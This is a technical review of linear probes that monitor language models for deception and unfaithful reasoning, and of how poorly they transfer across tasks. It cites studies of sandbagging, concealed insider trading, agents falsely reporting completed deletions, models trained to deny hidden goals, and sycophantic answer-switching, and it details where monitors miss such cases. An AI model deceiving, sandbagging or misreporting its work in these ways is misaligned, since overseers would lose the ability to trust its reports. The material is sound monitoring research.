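Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reported that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transferred well. They trained it on true statements with the endings cut off, pairing each statement with both an honest and a deceptive instruction, as Natarajan and colleagues later did. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on realistic scenarios, including concealed insider trading and sandbagging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* notes that the probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

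Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The average AUROC was 0.689, with values from 0.374 to 0.984. On sandbagging it was 0.518, compared with the more than 0.96 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported. Both the model and the responses were different, so these two figures don't show which change lowered the score. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was present in Gemma's activations.

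They then tried different pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, such as one for concealment and another for lying under pressure. The probe with the best average on a validation set raised the mean AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The advantage of a matching instruction therefore seems partly real, though 0.797 probably overstates what a developer could achieve without labels from the target dataset.

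Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of true statements explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent and that developers should match a probe to the kind of deception they worry about. But these percentages depend on which options they compared. The instructions covered many kinds of deception, while the statements were all simple facts. A larger change of task, such as from stating facts to solving algebra problems, could explain much more than 2.5% of the variation.

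Transfer was much worse in a 2026 test on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher took the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging responses that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released, ran them through each model, and trained a probe on each dataset. On held-out examples from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 transfers to a different dataset, the average AUROC was 0.468.

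Within that average, probes trained on role-playing scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models. Reversing their scores would have given about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do so requires sandbagging labels. The role-playing data are free-form conversations, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's sandbagging probe was almost perfect on its own dataset, which suggests that a superficial cue may separate the classes there.

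These results are compatible with the good transfer in the 70B model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on pairs with identical text, whereas the later test used the scenarios themselves as training data, and their deceptive and honest responses differ in many ways. The small models also processed responses that the larger one had written, so they weren't deceiving anyone. A probe on such a model can detect only what the model infers from the text.

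### Lying to agree with the user

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, included a label closer to unfaithfulness. They asked models science and maths questions, then asked again with a note in which a supposed expert favoured an answer. They labelled the response a sycophantic lie if the model changed its answer to agree, and used it as a control if the model kept its original answer. This intervention label is much like the one in the running example, except that it doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the expert's view.

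On Llama-3.3-70B, probes carried over well among five kinds of true and false statement, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and claims about fictional characters, but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies. Averaging over the whole table would have hidden this failure, which matters most for a hint probe. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so the failure again came from the frozen probe weights.

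The failure also depended on the model's training. Ying and colleagues repeated part of the test on base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. Probes for true and false statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. The questions and labelling method were the same, so the difference probably comes from the change in weights.

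A similarity measure between the source probe and a probe trained on the target predicted almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98). The measure compares the two probes' weight vectors along the directions in which the target activations vary. When the scores are centred on their average, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The measure helps explain a failure to transfer, but the developer can't use it to predict one because training the second probe requires target labels.

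### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

Suppose a probe catches only 18.9% of unfaithful traces at any false-positive rate below 2%, and all of them at any higher rate. Its AUROC is 0.02 × 0.189 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.984. AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally, but a monitor with many traces to check has to operate at low rates, which make up very little of the range.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found almost exactly this. They had AI agents carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and other applications, and checked the agents' reports against records of what they had done. In one case, an agent ran out of permitted queries before deleting anything, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. A language model judge labelled such reports, and the researchers then trained probes to detect them.

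| Probe for | Deceptive / other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any deceptive report | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The 18.9% is 7 of 37 runs, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 10% and 34%. Even so, the share caught differs greatly between the 1% and 5% false-alarm rates. Those rates are per turn, while the share caught is of whole runs, which averaged 16 turns. A 1% rate per turn could mean false alarms in more than 1% of runs.

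Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the 1% did apply to runs. Zhang and colleagues judged 1.73% of GPT-6 Astra's runs deceptive, or about 17 in 1,000. In 1,000 runs, the probe would catch about 3 of those 17 and raise about 10 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to catch all 17 would raise about 49 false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than the agents' own. The experiment shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still have low recall at a strict threshold, but it can't show whether an agent's own activations would reveal more. The developer of the algebra probe should report recall at a false-positive rate acceptable for the monitor, with the threshold fixed on the source task. The developer should also report the actual false-positive rate on commonsense questions if it differs from the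 intended one.

### Which arrow would explain the result?

Adding an arrow from the selection node S to the diagram can explain a failure, but more than one arrow may fit. The table lists two candidates for each of several results, using the same variables as the diagram for the algebra probe.

| Result | One possible explanation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on instructed justifications fail on human labels | S → E: the instruction fixes the answer before the reasoning starts | S → Y: instructions and annotators define different labels |
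| Llama's hint probe transfers from maths but not from logic | S → A: the model fails logic questions for different reasons | S → R: it writes different kinds of justification |
| Role-playing probes rank sandbagging responses backwards | S → Q: one dataset is free-form and the other multiple-choice | S → Y: the labels mark different kinds of deception |
| A matching instruction improves a deception probe | S → Y: the new instruction defines a more similar label | S → R: it produces activations more like those in the target |
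| Probes for true and false statements fail on sycophantic lies | S → Y: one label concerns truth, the other a change of answer | S → Q: the prompts in one dataset contain an expert's opinion |

For deception data, R stands for the response and whatever the model computes while reading or writing it. The explanations in a given row can both be true, and the published results don't distinguish between them. Telling them apart would take further experiments, such as rewriting the sandbagging questions as free-form conversations while keeping the label the same.

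A diagram drawn after the test can fit any outcome, because an arrow from S allows for a difference without requiring one. Yoo and Skapars found an AUROC of 0.606 from role-playing to sandbagging on Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 15. The test on small models found 0.157 for the same model and the same two kinds of task, at about layer 9. Someone who saw only one of these figures, whichever it was, could explain it with the same arrow for the change of format.

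Only the diagram's missing arrows have implications that data could contradict, so the developer should draw the diagram and write down those implications before looking at any commonsense labels. Suppose the diagram implies that, among hard questions, the algebra probe's scores for each class have the same distribution in both families. Recall on hard commonsense questions should then equal recall on hard algebra questions. The developer can decide in advance to accept a difference of up to ten percentage points, and to collect enough traces to detect a larger one. If recall is 25 points lower on the commonsense questions, the developer has left out at least one arrow and needs new data to find out which.

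## Collecting the data that restores transfer

The data needed to repair a failing probe depend on which arrow from the selection node S the developer left out. A large random sample of labelled commonsense traces would help in every case, but it costs the most, and some differences between task families can be corrected for without target labels. The table lists the cheapest data for each arrow.

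| S points at | What differs | Cheapest data | How to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | The mix of questions | Unlabelled target traces, with difficulty and format recorded | Reweight the source traces |
| H | The hints | New runs of the source questions with the target's hints | Refit the probe |
| Y (the rule) | The definition of the label | Source traces relabelled under the target's definition | Refit the probe |
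| Y (the frequency) | How common unfaithful traces are | Unlabelled target traces | Estimate the frequency and shift the scores |
| A, E, R or X | The link between features and label | Labelled target traces | Choose new directions or refit |

Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas for Los Angeles and New York also differ in which New York data they require, and none requires a second trial there. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) notes that transporting a classifier can likewise save analysts the cost of collecting data.

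### Reweighting when the mix of questions differs

Suppose that S points only at Q, and that difficulty captures everything about a question that matters here. Traces on equally hard questions then behave alike in both families, and only the mix differs. The developer can correct for this by giving each labelled algebra trace the weight

w = share of target traces with the same difficulty / share of source traces with that difficulty

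If 75% of algebra traces and 25% of commonsense traces come from hard questions, each algebra trace gets a weight of 1/3 if its question is hard and 3 if it is easy. Suppose half of the traces on hard questions are unfaithful and the probe catches 90% of these, while a fifth of the traces on easy questions are unfaithful and the probe catches 50%. Recall is then 85% on algebra, and the weighted algebra traces give an estimate of 68% for commonsense, without any labelled commonsense traces. If 68% is too low, refitting the probe with the same weights gives easy questions more influence on the fit.

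Weighting makes the estimates noisier, because a few traces can dominate them. A common measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports it for weighted samples at Pinterest. In the example, 1,000 weighted algebra traces give about as much precision as 430 unweighted ones. If only 2% of the algebra traces came from easy questions, 20 traces would have to represent three quarters of the target, and the effective sample size would fall to about 35. If none came from easy questions, weighting could not make up for the gap.

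The developer also needs a difficulty rating for both families. This could be how often the model's unaided answers agree across repeated runs, which takes computing time to measure but doesn't require an answer key. If the families also differ in something nobody recorded, such as whether the model saw the questions in training, weighting by difficulty won't correct for it.

A developer who wants only one number may need fewer records. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a Finnish trial of a programme against cognitive decline. To predict the risk in each arm for an American population, researchers need to know blood pressure and a gene variant. To predict the difference between the arms, they need only blood pressure, because the gene adds the same risk in both. But they can leave out the gene only if they assume that its effect and the programme's effect add up, and a similar assumption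 would be at least as hard to defend for a probe.

### Repairs that use only source questions

If the algebra questions had hints in metadata tags and the commonsense questions will have them in expert remarks, the developer can ask the algebra questions again with the hints in expert remarks. Rerunning each question without the hint supplies the labels, as before. This works because the developer controls the hints, so it doesn't help if nobody knows what will sway the model in the target task.

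When the source and target use different labelling rules, the developer can also correct for this with source data. Suppose the developer trained the probe on intervention labels, but in the target it needs to predict whether an expert would call the reasoning unfaithful. Experts can annotate the existing algebra traces, and the developer can refit the probe on their labels. Collecting more intervention labels, in either family, would be wasteful because the probe has to predict a different label.

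### Estimating how common unfaithful traces are

When only the frequency of unfaithful traces differs, recall and the false-positive rate carry over, and the share of traces that the probe flags reveals the new frequency. Suppose the probe has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on algebra, and flags 11.4% of unlabelled commonsense traces. If π is the share of unfaithful commonsense traces, then

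flagged share = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.114 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.02

Two percent of the traces are unfaithful, but the probe flags almost six times as many. The developer can then lower every score by the constant that fits the new 2% frequency.

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and gives its uncertainty. Suppose the developer has 10,000 unlabelled commonsense traces and measured the probe's error rates on 400 unfaithful and 600 faithful algebra traces. The standard error of π is then 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 5.5%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-positive rate. With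 10,000 faithful algebra traces, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each class first and using the results to divide the remaining budget, which here would mean spending almost all of it on faithful traces.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the error rates don't carry over. Suppose the true frequency is still 2%, but one of the rates differs on commonsense questions.

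| What changes on commonsense | Flagged share | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate is 12% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| False-positive rate is 8% | 9.4% | −0.8% |
| Recall is 60% | 11.0% | 1.4% |

A change of two points in the false-positive rate distorts the estimate more than a change of twenty points in recall. Dobi and colleagues explain that when positives are rare, almost every item could produce a false alarm, while missed positives can only remove part of a small number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. Under that rule, the developer in the third row would report no unfaithful traces in a family that has 20 per 1,000. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a language model judge flagged nothing in one test,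 so the formula had nothing to correct.

Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the calibration and test data are distributed differently, but only under the label-shift assumption that the judge's verdict depends on nothing except the true label. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. The bias grows as the gap between recall and the false-positive rate shrinks, because the formula divides by that gap. For a weak probe with a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.7, the two-point change in the table would shift the estimate by almost ten points.

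In Fiedler's experiment, one judge had a gap of 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's. Using the same error rates for both models could reverse their ranking and give a confidence interval that excluded the correct answer. If error rates differ this much between two models answering the same questions, they could easily differ between algebra and commonsense questions.

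The developer can use the unlabelled traces for a partial check by repeating the calculation at a stricter threshold, for instance one with 50% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on algebra. If 5% of commonsense traces score above it, the formula gives (0.05 − 0.02)/0.48, or about 6%. This contradicts the first estimate of 2%, so the distribution of scores within at least one class must have changed. Agreement between thresholds is weaker evidence that the distributions have not changed, because wrong estimates can also agree.

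### When target labels are unavoidable

In an earlier example, skipped steps accompanied unfaithful reasoning on algebra but faithful reasoning on commonsense questions. The developer could use unlabelled commonsense traces to measure how common skipped steps are, but would need labels to learn whether they accompany faithful or unfaithful reasoning.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, work out how many labels such problems require. If the label's mechanism is the same in both domains and its inputs are known, the predictor's error shrinks as the source data grow. If the mechanism may differ in any way, the error shrinks only as fast as it would with the labelled target data alone.

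In a middle case, the mechanism stays the same but uses different inputs. In their example, the label is a digit that equals X₁ − X₂ in the source domain and X₃ − X₂ in the target, modulo 10 and with some noise. No set of inputs predicts the label in the same way in both domains, but the subtraction carries over. Someone who doesn't know which inputs matter can fit at most 98 candidate predictors and use a few labelled target examples to pick the best.

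They simulated longer chains of such operations. Their search matched a method that was given the true structure after about 5 target examples if the examples included the intermediate steps, and after about 15 if they didn't. When the last step in the target was a multiplication, which never occurred in the source, the search did no better than training on the target examples alone. Pooling source and target data did clearly worse than either.

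These simulations use a few discrete variables with no hidden common causes, so the figures of 5 and 15 don't apply to a probe on 4,096 activations. Such a probe may still need fewer labels, because picking a predictor from a short list takes fewer than learning one from scratch. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) makes a similar point about candidate models that differ from a base model in only a few directions.

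### How many traces to label

Even measuring a probe takes many labels when unfaithful traces are rare. To estimate a rate *r* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

Estimating a recall near 0.8 to within 0.1 takes 62 unfaithful traces. If 2% of commonsense traces are unfaithful, finding 62 means labelling about 3,100 random traces. Halving that margin to 0.05 takes four times as many, or about 12,300. Estimating a false-positive rate near 10% to within two points takes about 865 faithful traces, far fewer than the 3,100 random traces contain.

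The developer can estimate precision by labelling only the traces that the probe flags. With the rates in the example, precision is 14%, and about 185 flagged traces are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Estimating recall also requires labelling unflagged traces, because recall depends on how many unfaithful traces the probe missed. Among 100,000 commonsense traces, the probe would leave 88,600 unflagged, and only 400 of those would be unfaithful. Estimating recall to within 0.1 would therefore take about 2,950 labels even with the best split between flagged and unflagged traces, hardly fewer than with random sampling.

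Using the full score can save more if the missed traces tend to lie just below the threshold. Dobi and colleagues do this to measure how often Pinterest's users see content that breaks its rules. They give every item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for items with higher risk scores, and weight each selected item by the inverse of its chance. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the scores are poor, and it becomes more precise as the scores improve.

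Traces to be labeled for training should be chosen differently. *Regularized Transport Weights* (Guo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which target examples to label and reweights the source data in a single step, favoring examples from parts of the target that the source covers poorly. On standard benchmarks, a few labels chosen this way improved accuracy significantly. The same labels would give a distorted estimate of recall, because the method doesn't choose them at random.

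### Planting hints in the target task

Planted hints make unfaithful traces less rare and replace expert judgement with computing time. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used them to test probes for falsehoods, with questions from MMLU:

1. Ask each question ten times without a hint and keep it only if all ten answers agree.
2. Add a hint, attributed to an answer key, that names either the model's own answer or a different one.
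3. Run each hinted prompt up to 16 times, until the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the answer key in its response.
4. Pair a response that keeps the model's own answer with one that switches, on the same question.

This left between 197 and 601 questions per model. The first step removes most of the answers that would have switched by chance. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 80% of the time, that question has only about an 11% chance of passing the filter. Pairing responses to the same question also keeps difficulty from correlating with the label. Wrong answers may still correlate with the label, because an answer that a model gives all ten times is usually right. The developer should therefore include questions that the model reliably gets wrong.

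The recipe needs one more change for unfaithful reasoning, because Hollinsworth and colleagues let the chain of thought mention the answer key. They could allow this because they removed the chain of thought before the probe read anything. In the two model families where they also tested the probes with the reasoning left in, the reasoning named the hint in 98% to 100% of the switched cases. Almost none of these traces would count as unfaithful by the running example's definition. If 2% of switched answers come with reasoning that leaves out the hint, finding 62 of them takes 3,100 switched answers. Producing those answers requires only machine runs, but a hint that the model acknowledges less often would still be a better choice. One such hint in Young's experiment claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

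Planted hints don't show how common unfaithful reasoning is in ordinary use, and they miss several natural kinds of it:

- a general lean towards one answer, like the tendency to answer no that Arcuschin and colleagues found by swapping the items in a comparison;
- an answer that the model settles on before writing, with no hint in the prompt, and then justifies;
- reliance on a hint that names the answer the model would have given anyway;
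- the influence of some part of the prompt that nobody thought to remove.

A probe could catch 80% of the planted cases of unfaithful reasoning but few of the cases in ordinary commonsense traces. To check, the developer would need experts to annotate at least a small random sample of these ordinary traces.

### Choosing directions instead of refitting

A developer with some target labels can use them to choose which directions in the activations the probe may use, then fit the probe's weights on the source data. Yoo and Skapars improved their role-playing probe on sandbagging this way. Their 100 candidate directions were principal components, the directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. They started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target responses, stopping when the gain was 0.001 or less.

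The search needed 8 to 15 components. It also raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on a dataset where an AI trader reports on its own insider trading. On both targets, the result was close to that of a probe trained on the target itself.

It isn't clear that this saves any labels. Each search used about 500 of the 621 usable sandbagging responses. With that many labels, the developer could train a probe directly on the target and get a slightly higher AUROC. There are also about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components out of 100, compared with Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's 98 candidates. Yoo and Skapars present the search as an upper bound on what source-trained weights can achieve, and didn't test it with only a few dozen labels.

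Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without any target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. One component with a good rating contrasted denials and deflections with specific details. Another, which mainly separated talk of medical leave from talk of project status, got a 3. No rating exceeded 6, and they kept the 19 components that got a 6 in two separate runs.

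| Target | Original probe | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with target labels | Share of the gap closed by descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The original probe already did well on the other insider-trading dataset, which left little room for improvement. The method did worst on sandbagging, the target least like role-playing, where the developer would need it most. The language model was guessing which features have no arrow from S in the diagram. Its guesses seem better than nothing, but they come from one model and one source with only 231 usable responses, 59 of them honest. Someone would also have to check whether descriptions of the components of a reasoning trace are as easy to judge.

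### More sources and more varied ones

When the source dataset is small, another remedy is to collect many more labelled traces from many more families. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for falsehoods with FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. In half of them, the model states something that it has good reason to believe is false, usually because the transcript itself contradicts it. The same labels therefore work for almost any model.

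About three quarters of the transcripts come from older datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and FIBS includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the first answer was a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on 3,000 to 153,000 of these transcripts and tested how well they detected AI agents pursuing a hidden task alongside their assigned one. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full training set raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe type and model, but by only 0.01 or less in ten of them. The gain was clearly more than chance in nine of the 12.

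Varying the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed made much less difference. Of 108 comparisons on one model, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a slight loss. Most of the clear gains were in comparisons of several families with just one. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

This is surprising if one expects each new family to expose more unreliable cues. One possible reason is that 19 of the 28 families use the same kind of added question, so another family may add few new mechanisms. Another is that the probes were trained on all the families pooled, which discards the differences between families that methods like invariant risk minimization are designed to use. The result is therefore stronger evidence about adding families to a pool than about comparing them.

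FIBS probes also carried over to falsehoods that the transcript alone can't reveal. Two models may deny a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Since the text gives no clue, the probe must have detected something about the model itself. But the model's own preference for answering yes or no when asked whether it had been truthful separated the denials about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

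Their test with planted hints is closer to the running example. After the model had answered, they asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, filled in "Yes" as its reply, and applied the probe to that exchange. For most of the larger models, the best probes separated true from false replies almost perfectly. A developer could ask the same question after each commonsense trace, but the probe would then be classifying a claim about the answer rather than the reasoning.

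FIBS is of little use for studying reasoning, because only 5.5% of its transcripts, from six families, contain any, and the main hint test removed it. Scores improved for the models tested with the reasoning left in, but the hint appeared in the reasoning more often when the model had switched its answer, so the probes may only have been detecting those mentions. A comparable collection for unfaithful reasoning would need chains of thought in every family, with labels that depend on the model that wrote the reasoning, so most of it would have to be remade for each new model.

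More source data also didn't guarantee a usable threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. On the hint test, one of their probe types flagged at most 7% of honest replies from most models, but for the two smallest models, that type and another flagged between 20% and 97%. A hundred labelled honest replies from each model would have been enough to detect these high false positive rates.

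## Bounding the error when transfer cannot be established

Sometimes the algebra data and the diagram don't determine the probe's error on commonsense questions, and the developer can't get commonsense labels. The developer can still ask how large the error could be. Many possible targets fit both the data and the diagram. If the diagram is right, the real target is one of them, so the probe's error on it can't exceed the probe's largest error across all of them.

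### Partial transportability

Jalaldoust and colleagues call a target quantity partially transportable if the source distributions and the selection diagram yield a number q_max such that

quantity in the target ≤ q_max

for every set of structural causal models, one per family, that reproduces the source distributions and agrees with the diagram. The bound is tight if no smaller number would do. The range of 20% to 80% in the earlier example with two features came from the same kind of reasoning. An error rate is never above 1, so a bound of 1 is useless, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) reserves the term for quantities that the sources confine to an interval narrower than 0 to 1.

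More algebra traces don't narrow the range. They make the estimate of the algebra distribution more precise, but the candidate targets all fit that distribution exactly and differ only in mechanisms that the algebra data don't determine.

Labelled target traces help, and with enough of them the bound becomes unnecessary. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim explain that the confidence region from target data alone shrinks as data are added, until it lies inside the bound. In their simulation, combining the bound with a small target sample clearly reduced the error, but the advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

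### Three classifiers and their worst targets

The simulation compares a causal predictor, an unstable one and one that uses an effect of the label. It shows what calculating the worst-case error adds to a test on the source domains. The label has ten yes/no causes and is 1 when an odd number of them are present, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A variable W records whether the flip happened, with an error rate that depends on the domain. A variable Z copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. The selection nodes point at the ten causes and at W.

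| Classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z alone | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with W can correct for the flip, so it errs only when W is wrong. By the equations, this happens 1%, 2% and 50% of the time. Slides by Jalaldoust and colleagues give the same figures, but the paper's table lists 1%, 4% and 49%. The classifier that uses only the causes can't detect the flip, so it errs whenever the flip occurs, which is 20% of the time in every domain. Z is wrong only when it copies W and W is wrong. Z copies W 10% of the time, so its error can't exceed 10% in any domain.

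The diagram also allows targets other than the one in the table. In one, W always records the opposite of what happened, and the first classifier is wrong every time. In another, the number of causes present is always odd and W is always right. The label is then 1 exactly when no flip occurred, so W is always the opposite of the label, and Z reaches its maximum error of 10%. The worst-case errors of the three classifiers are therefore 100%, 20% and 10%. Someone who looked only at the two sources would have picked the first classifier, whose worst-case error is 100%.

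### Finding the worst case in a two-variable model

For a model this simple, a few lines of reasoning are enough. Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a general method and demonstrate it on a yes/no feature X that affects a yes/no label Y, where a hidden factor may affect both. The target shares the mechanism of Y with source 1 and the mechanism of X with source 2. Their equations imply these distributions:

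| | X=0, Y=0 | X=0, Y=1 | X=1, Y=0 | X=1, Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 4.75% | 18.25% | 72.25% | 4.75% |
| Source 2 | 0.5% | 85.5% | 9% | 5% |

A classifier that always predicts the opposite of X errs when the two are equal, which is 9.5% of the time in source 1 and about 5.5% in source 2. To find its worst error in the target:

1. List the response types. However complicated the hidden factors are, in any single case Y can respond to X in only four ways: always 0, always 1, equal to X, or opposite to X. X has no observed cause, so it has two types, 0 and 1. Each domain is then described by eight probabilities, one for each pair of types.
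2. Require the probabilities for each source to reproduce that source's distribution.
3. Where the diagram has no selection arrow, force equality. The four types of Y must be as common in the target as in source 1, and X must be 1 as often as in source 2, which is 14% of the time. The hidden factor leaves open which types of X and Y occur together.
4. Among all the probabilities that meet these conditions, find those that make the target error largest. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve exactly.

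This example can be solved by hand. The data from source 1 allow Y to be "always 0" in 72.25% of cases, "always 1" in 18.25% and "equal to X" in 9.5%. The classifier errs in all the "equal to X" cases, in the "always 0" cases where X is 0, and in the "always 1" cases where X is 1. X is 1 in only 14% of target cases, so the error is highest when all of these are "always 1" cases. The classifier is then right only in the other 4.25% of cases, which are "always 1" cases where X is 0, and its error is 95.75%. A different choice of types brings the error down to 0.

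Even with two well-fitting sources and a correct diagram, we therefore know almost nothing about this classifier's target error. The other three possible rules (predict X, always 0, always 1) have worst cases at least as bad, and tossing a coin guarantees 50% error. Without the hidden factor, the chance of each label given X would be the same in the target as in source 1, and the classifier's target error would be exactly 18.6%. A probe's developer can rarely rule out a hidden factor, such as whether the model saw a question in training.

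Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst case of 0.18 for this classifier, from a numerical search, and conclude that no classifier has a better one. Their printed linear program contradicts this. Their figure is close to the 18.6% that would hold without a hidden factor, but it isn't clear why the search stopped there.

### Searching with neural networks

Listing every response type soon becomes impossible as causes are added, because a yes/no variable with *k* yes/no causes has 2^(2^k) of them. That is 16 for two causes and over four billion for five. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace each mechanism with a small neural network that takes the variable's causes and random noise as inputs. Two domains share a network wherever the diagram has no selection arrow. Training fits the networks to the source data while making the target error as large as that fit allows. To save computation,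 the method first estimates the parts that carry over directly from the sources, then searches only over the rest.

They also use the search to build better classifiers, in a procedure called causal robust optimization. It starts with any classifier, finds a bad target for it, and generates data from that target. It then refits the classifier to minimise its largest error over all the bad targets found so far. These steps repeat until a new search finds no target that is noticeably worse.

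The test of both methods used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least five. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. In the target, colour could relate to the label in any way.

| Classifier | Worst-case error found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled sources | 0.95 |
| Training for the smallest error in the worse source | 0.90 |
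| Invariant risk minimization | 0.65 |
| Trained on grey pictures | 0.25 |
| Causal robust optimization | about 0.25 |

The first bad target in the robust procedure paired green with the label 1, so the refitted classifier relied on colour. The next paired red with 1. Trained on both, the classifier ignored colour and used the digit's shape. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the first three methods is not quite fair, because only their procedure received the diagram.

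In another simulation, they predicted Alzheimer's disease in a hospital where the mechanism behind blood pressure might differ. In the worst case, predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance. One that used a symptom of the disease did better, so it was safer to use an effect of the label, as with Z.

A numerical search can miss the worst target, which makes the resulting bound too low. Besides the 0.18, this seems to have happened with the three classifiers above. The search found 90% for the classifier that uses W, where 100% is possible, and 5% for Z, where 10% is possible. The theorems guarantee a tight bound only if the optimisation succeeds. This kind of error is dangerous for a safety monitor because a failed search makes the worst-case error look smaller than it is. When the problem is small enough, the developer should solve it exactly.

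### From two variables to thousands of activations

The method's theory assumes discrete variables, a known diagram and overlap. A probe on 4,096 continuous activations probably meets none of these conditions.

Jalaldoust and colleagues could work with the coloured digits, despite the 2,352 pixel values in each picture, because the diagram allowed them to learn from the sources how a digit and a colour produce a picture. The only unknown mechanism was the choice between two colours. The equivalent for a probe would be a model of how a few named features produce the activations, valid for both algebra and commonsense questions. No such model seems to exist.

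A wrong diagram also makes the bound worthless. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested a related method by deliberately corrupting its information about which mechanisms match. The method's loss rose steadily from about 0.74 to 2.85, by which point it did worse than pooling all the data. Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that text and images are hard to describe with causal graphs, and consider their approach suited to problems where structural knowledge is available.

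Felekis and colleagues limit how far each mechanism may shift, instead of only naming which mechanisms may shift. Their method also gives intervals without target data, though the practical algorithm covers only linear models with additive noise. In their tests, the intervals contained the true value when the assumed limit was as large as the real shift. Specifying the direction of the shift in advance made the intervals several times narrower.

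### A proposal for the algebra probe

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the activations out of the diagram and keeping only the frozen probe's score, the label and a few named features. If these variables have few categories, the bounds are exact and need no neural search. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal.

A small invented example groups traces by one feature, difficulty, and by a score simplified to whether the probe flags the trace. Unlabelled commonsense traces give the size of each group, and labelled algebra traces give the share of each group that is unfaithful.

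| Group | Commonsense traces | Unfaithful share on algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, flagged | 100 | 80% |
| Hard, not flagged | 200 | 10% |
| Easy, flagged | 100 | 60% |
| Easy, not flagged | 600 | 5% |

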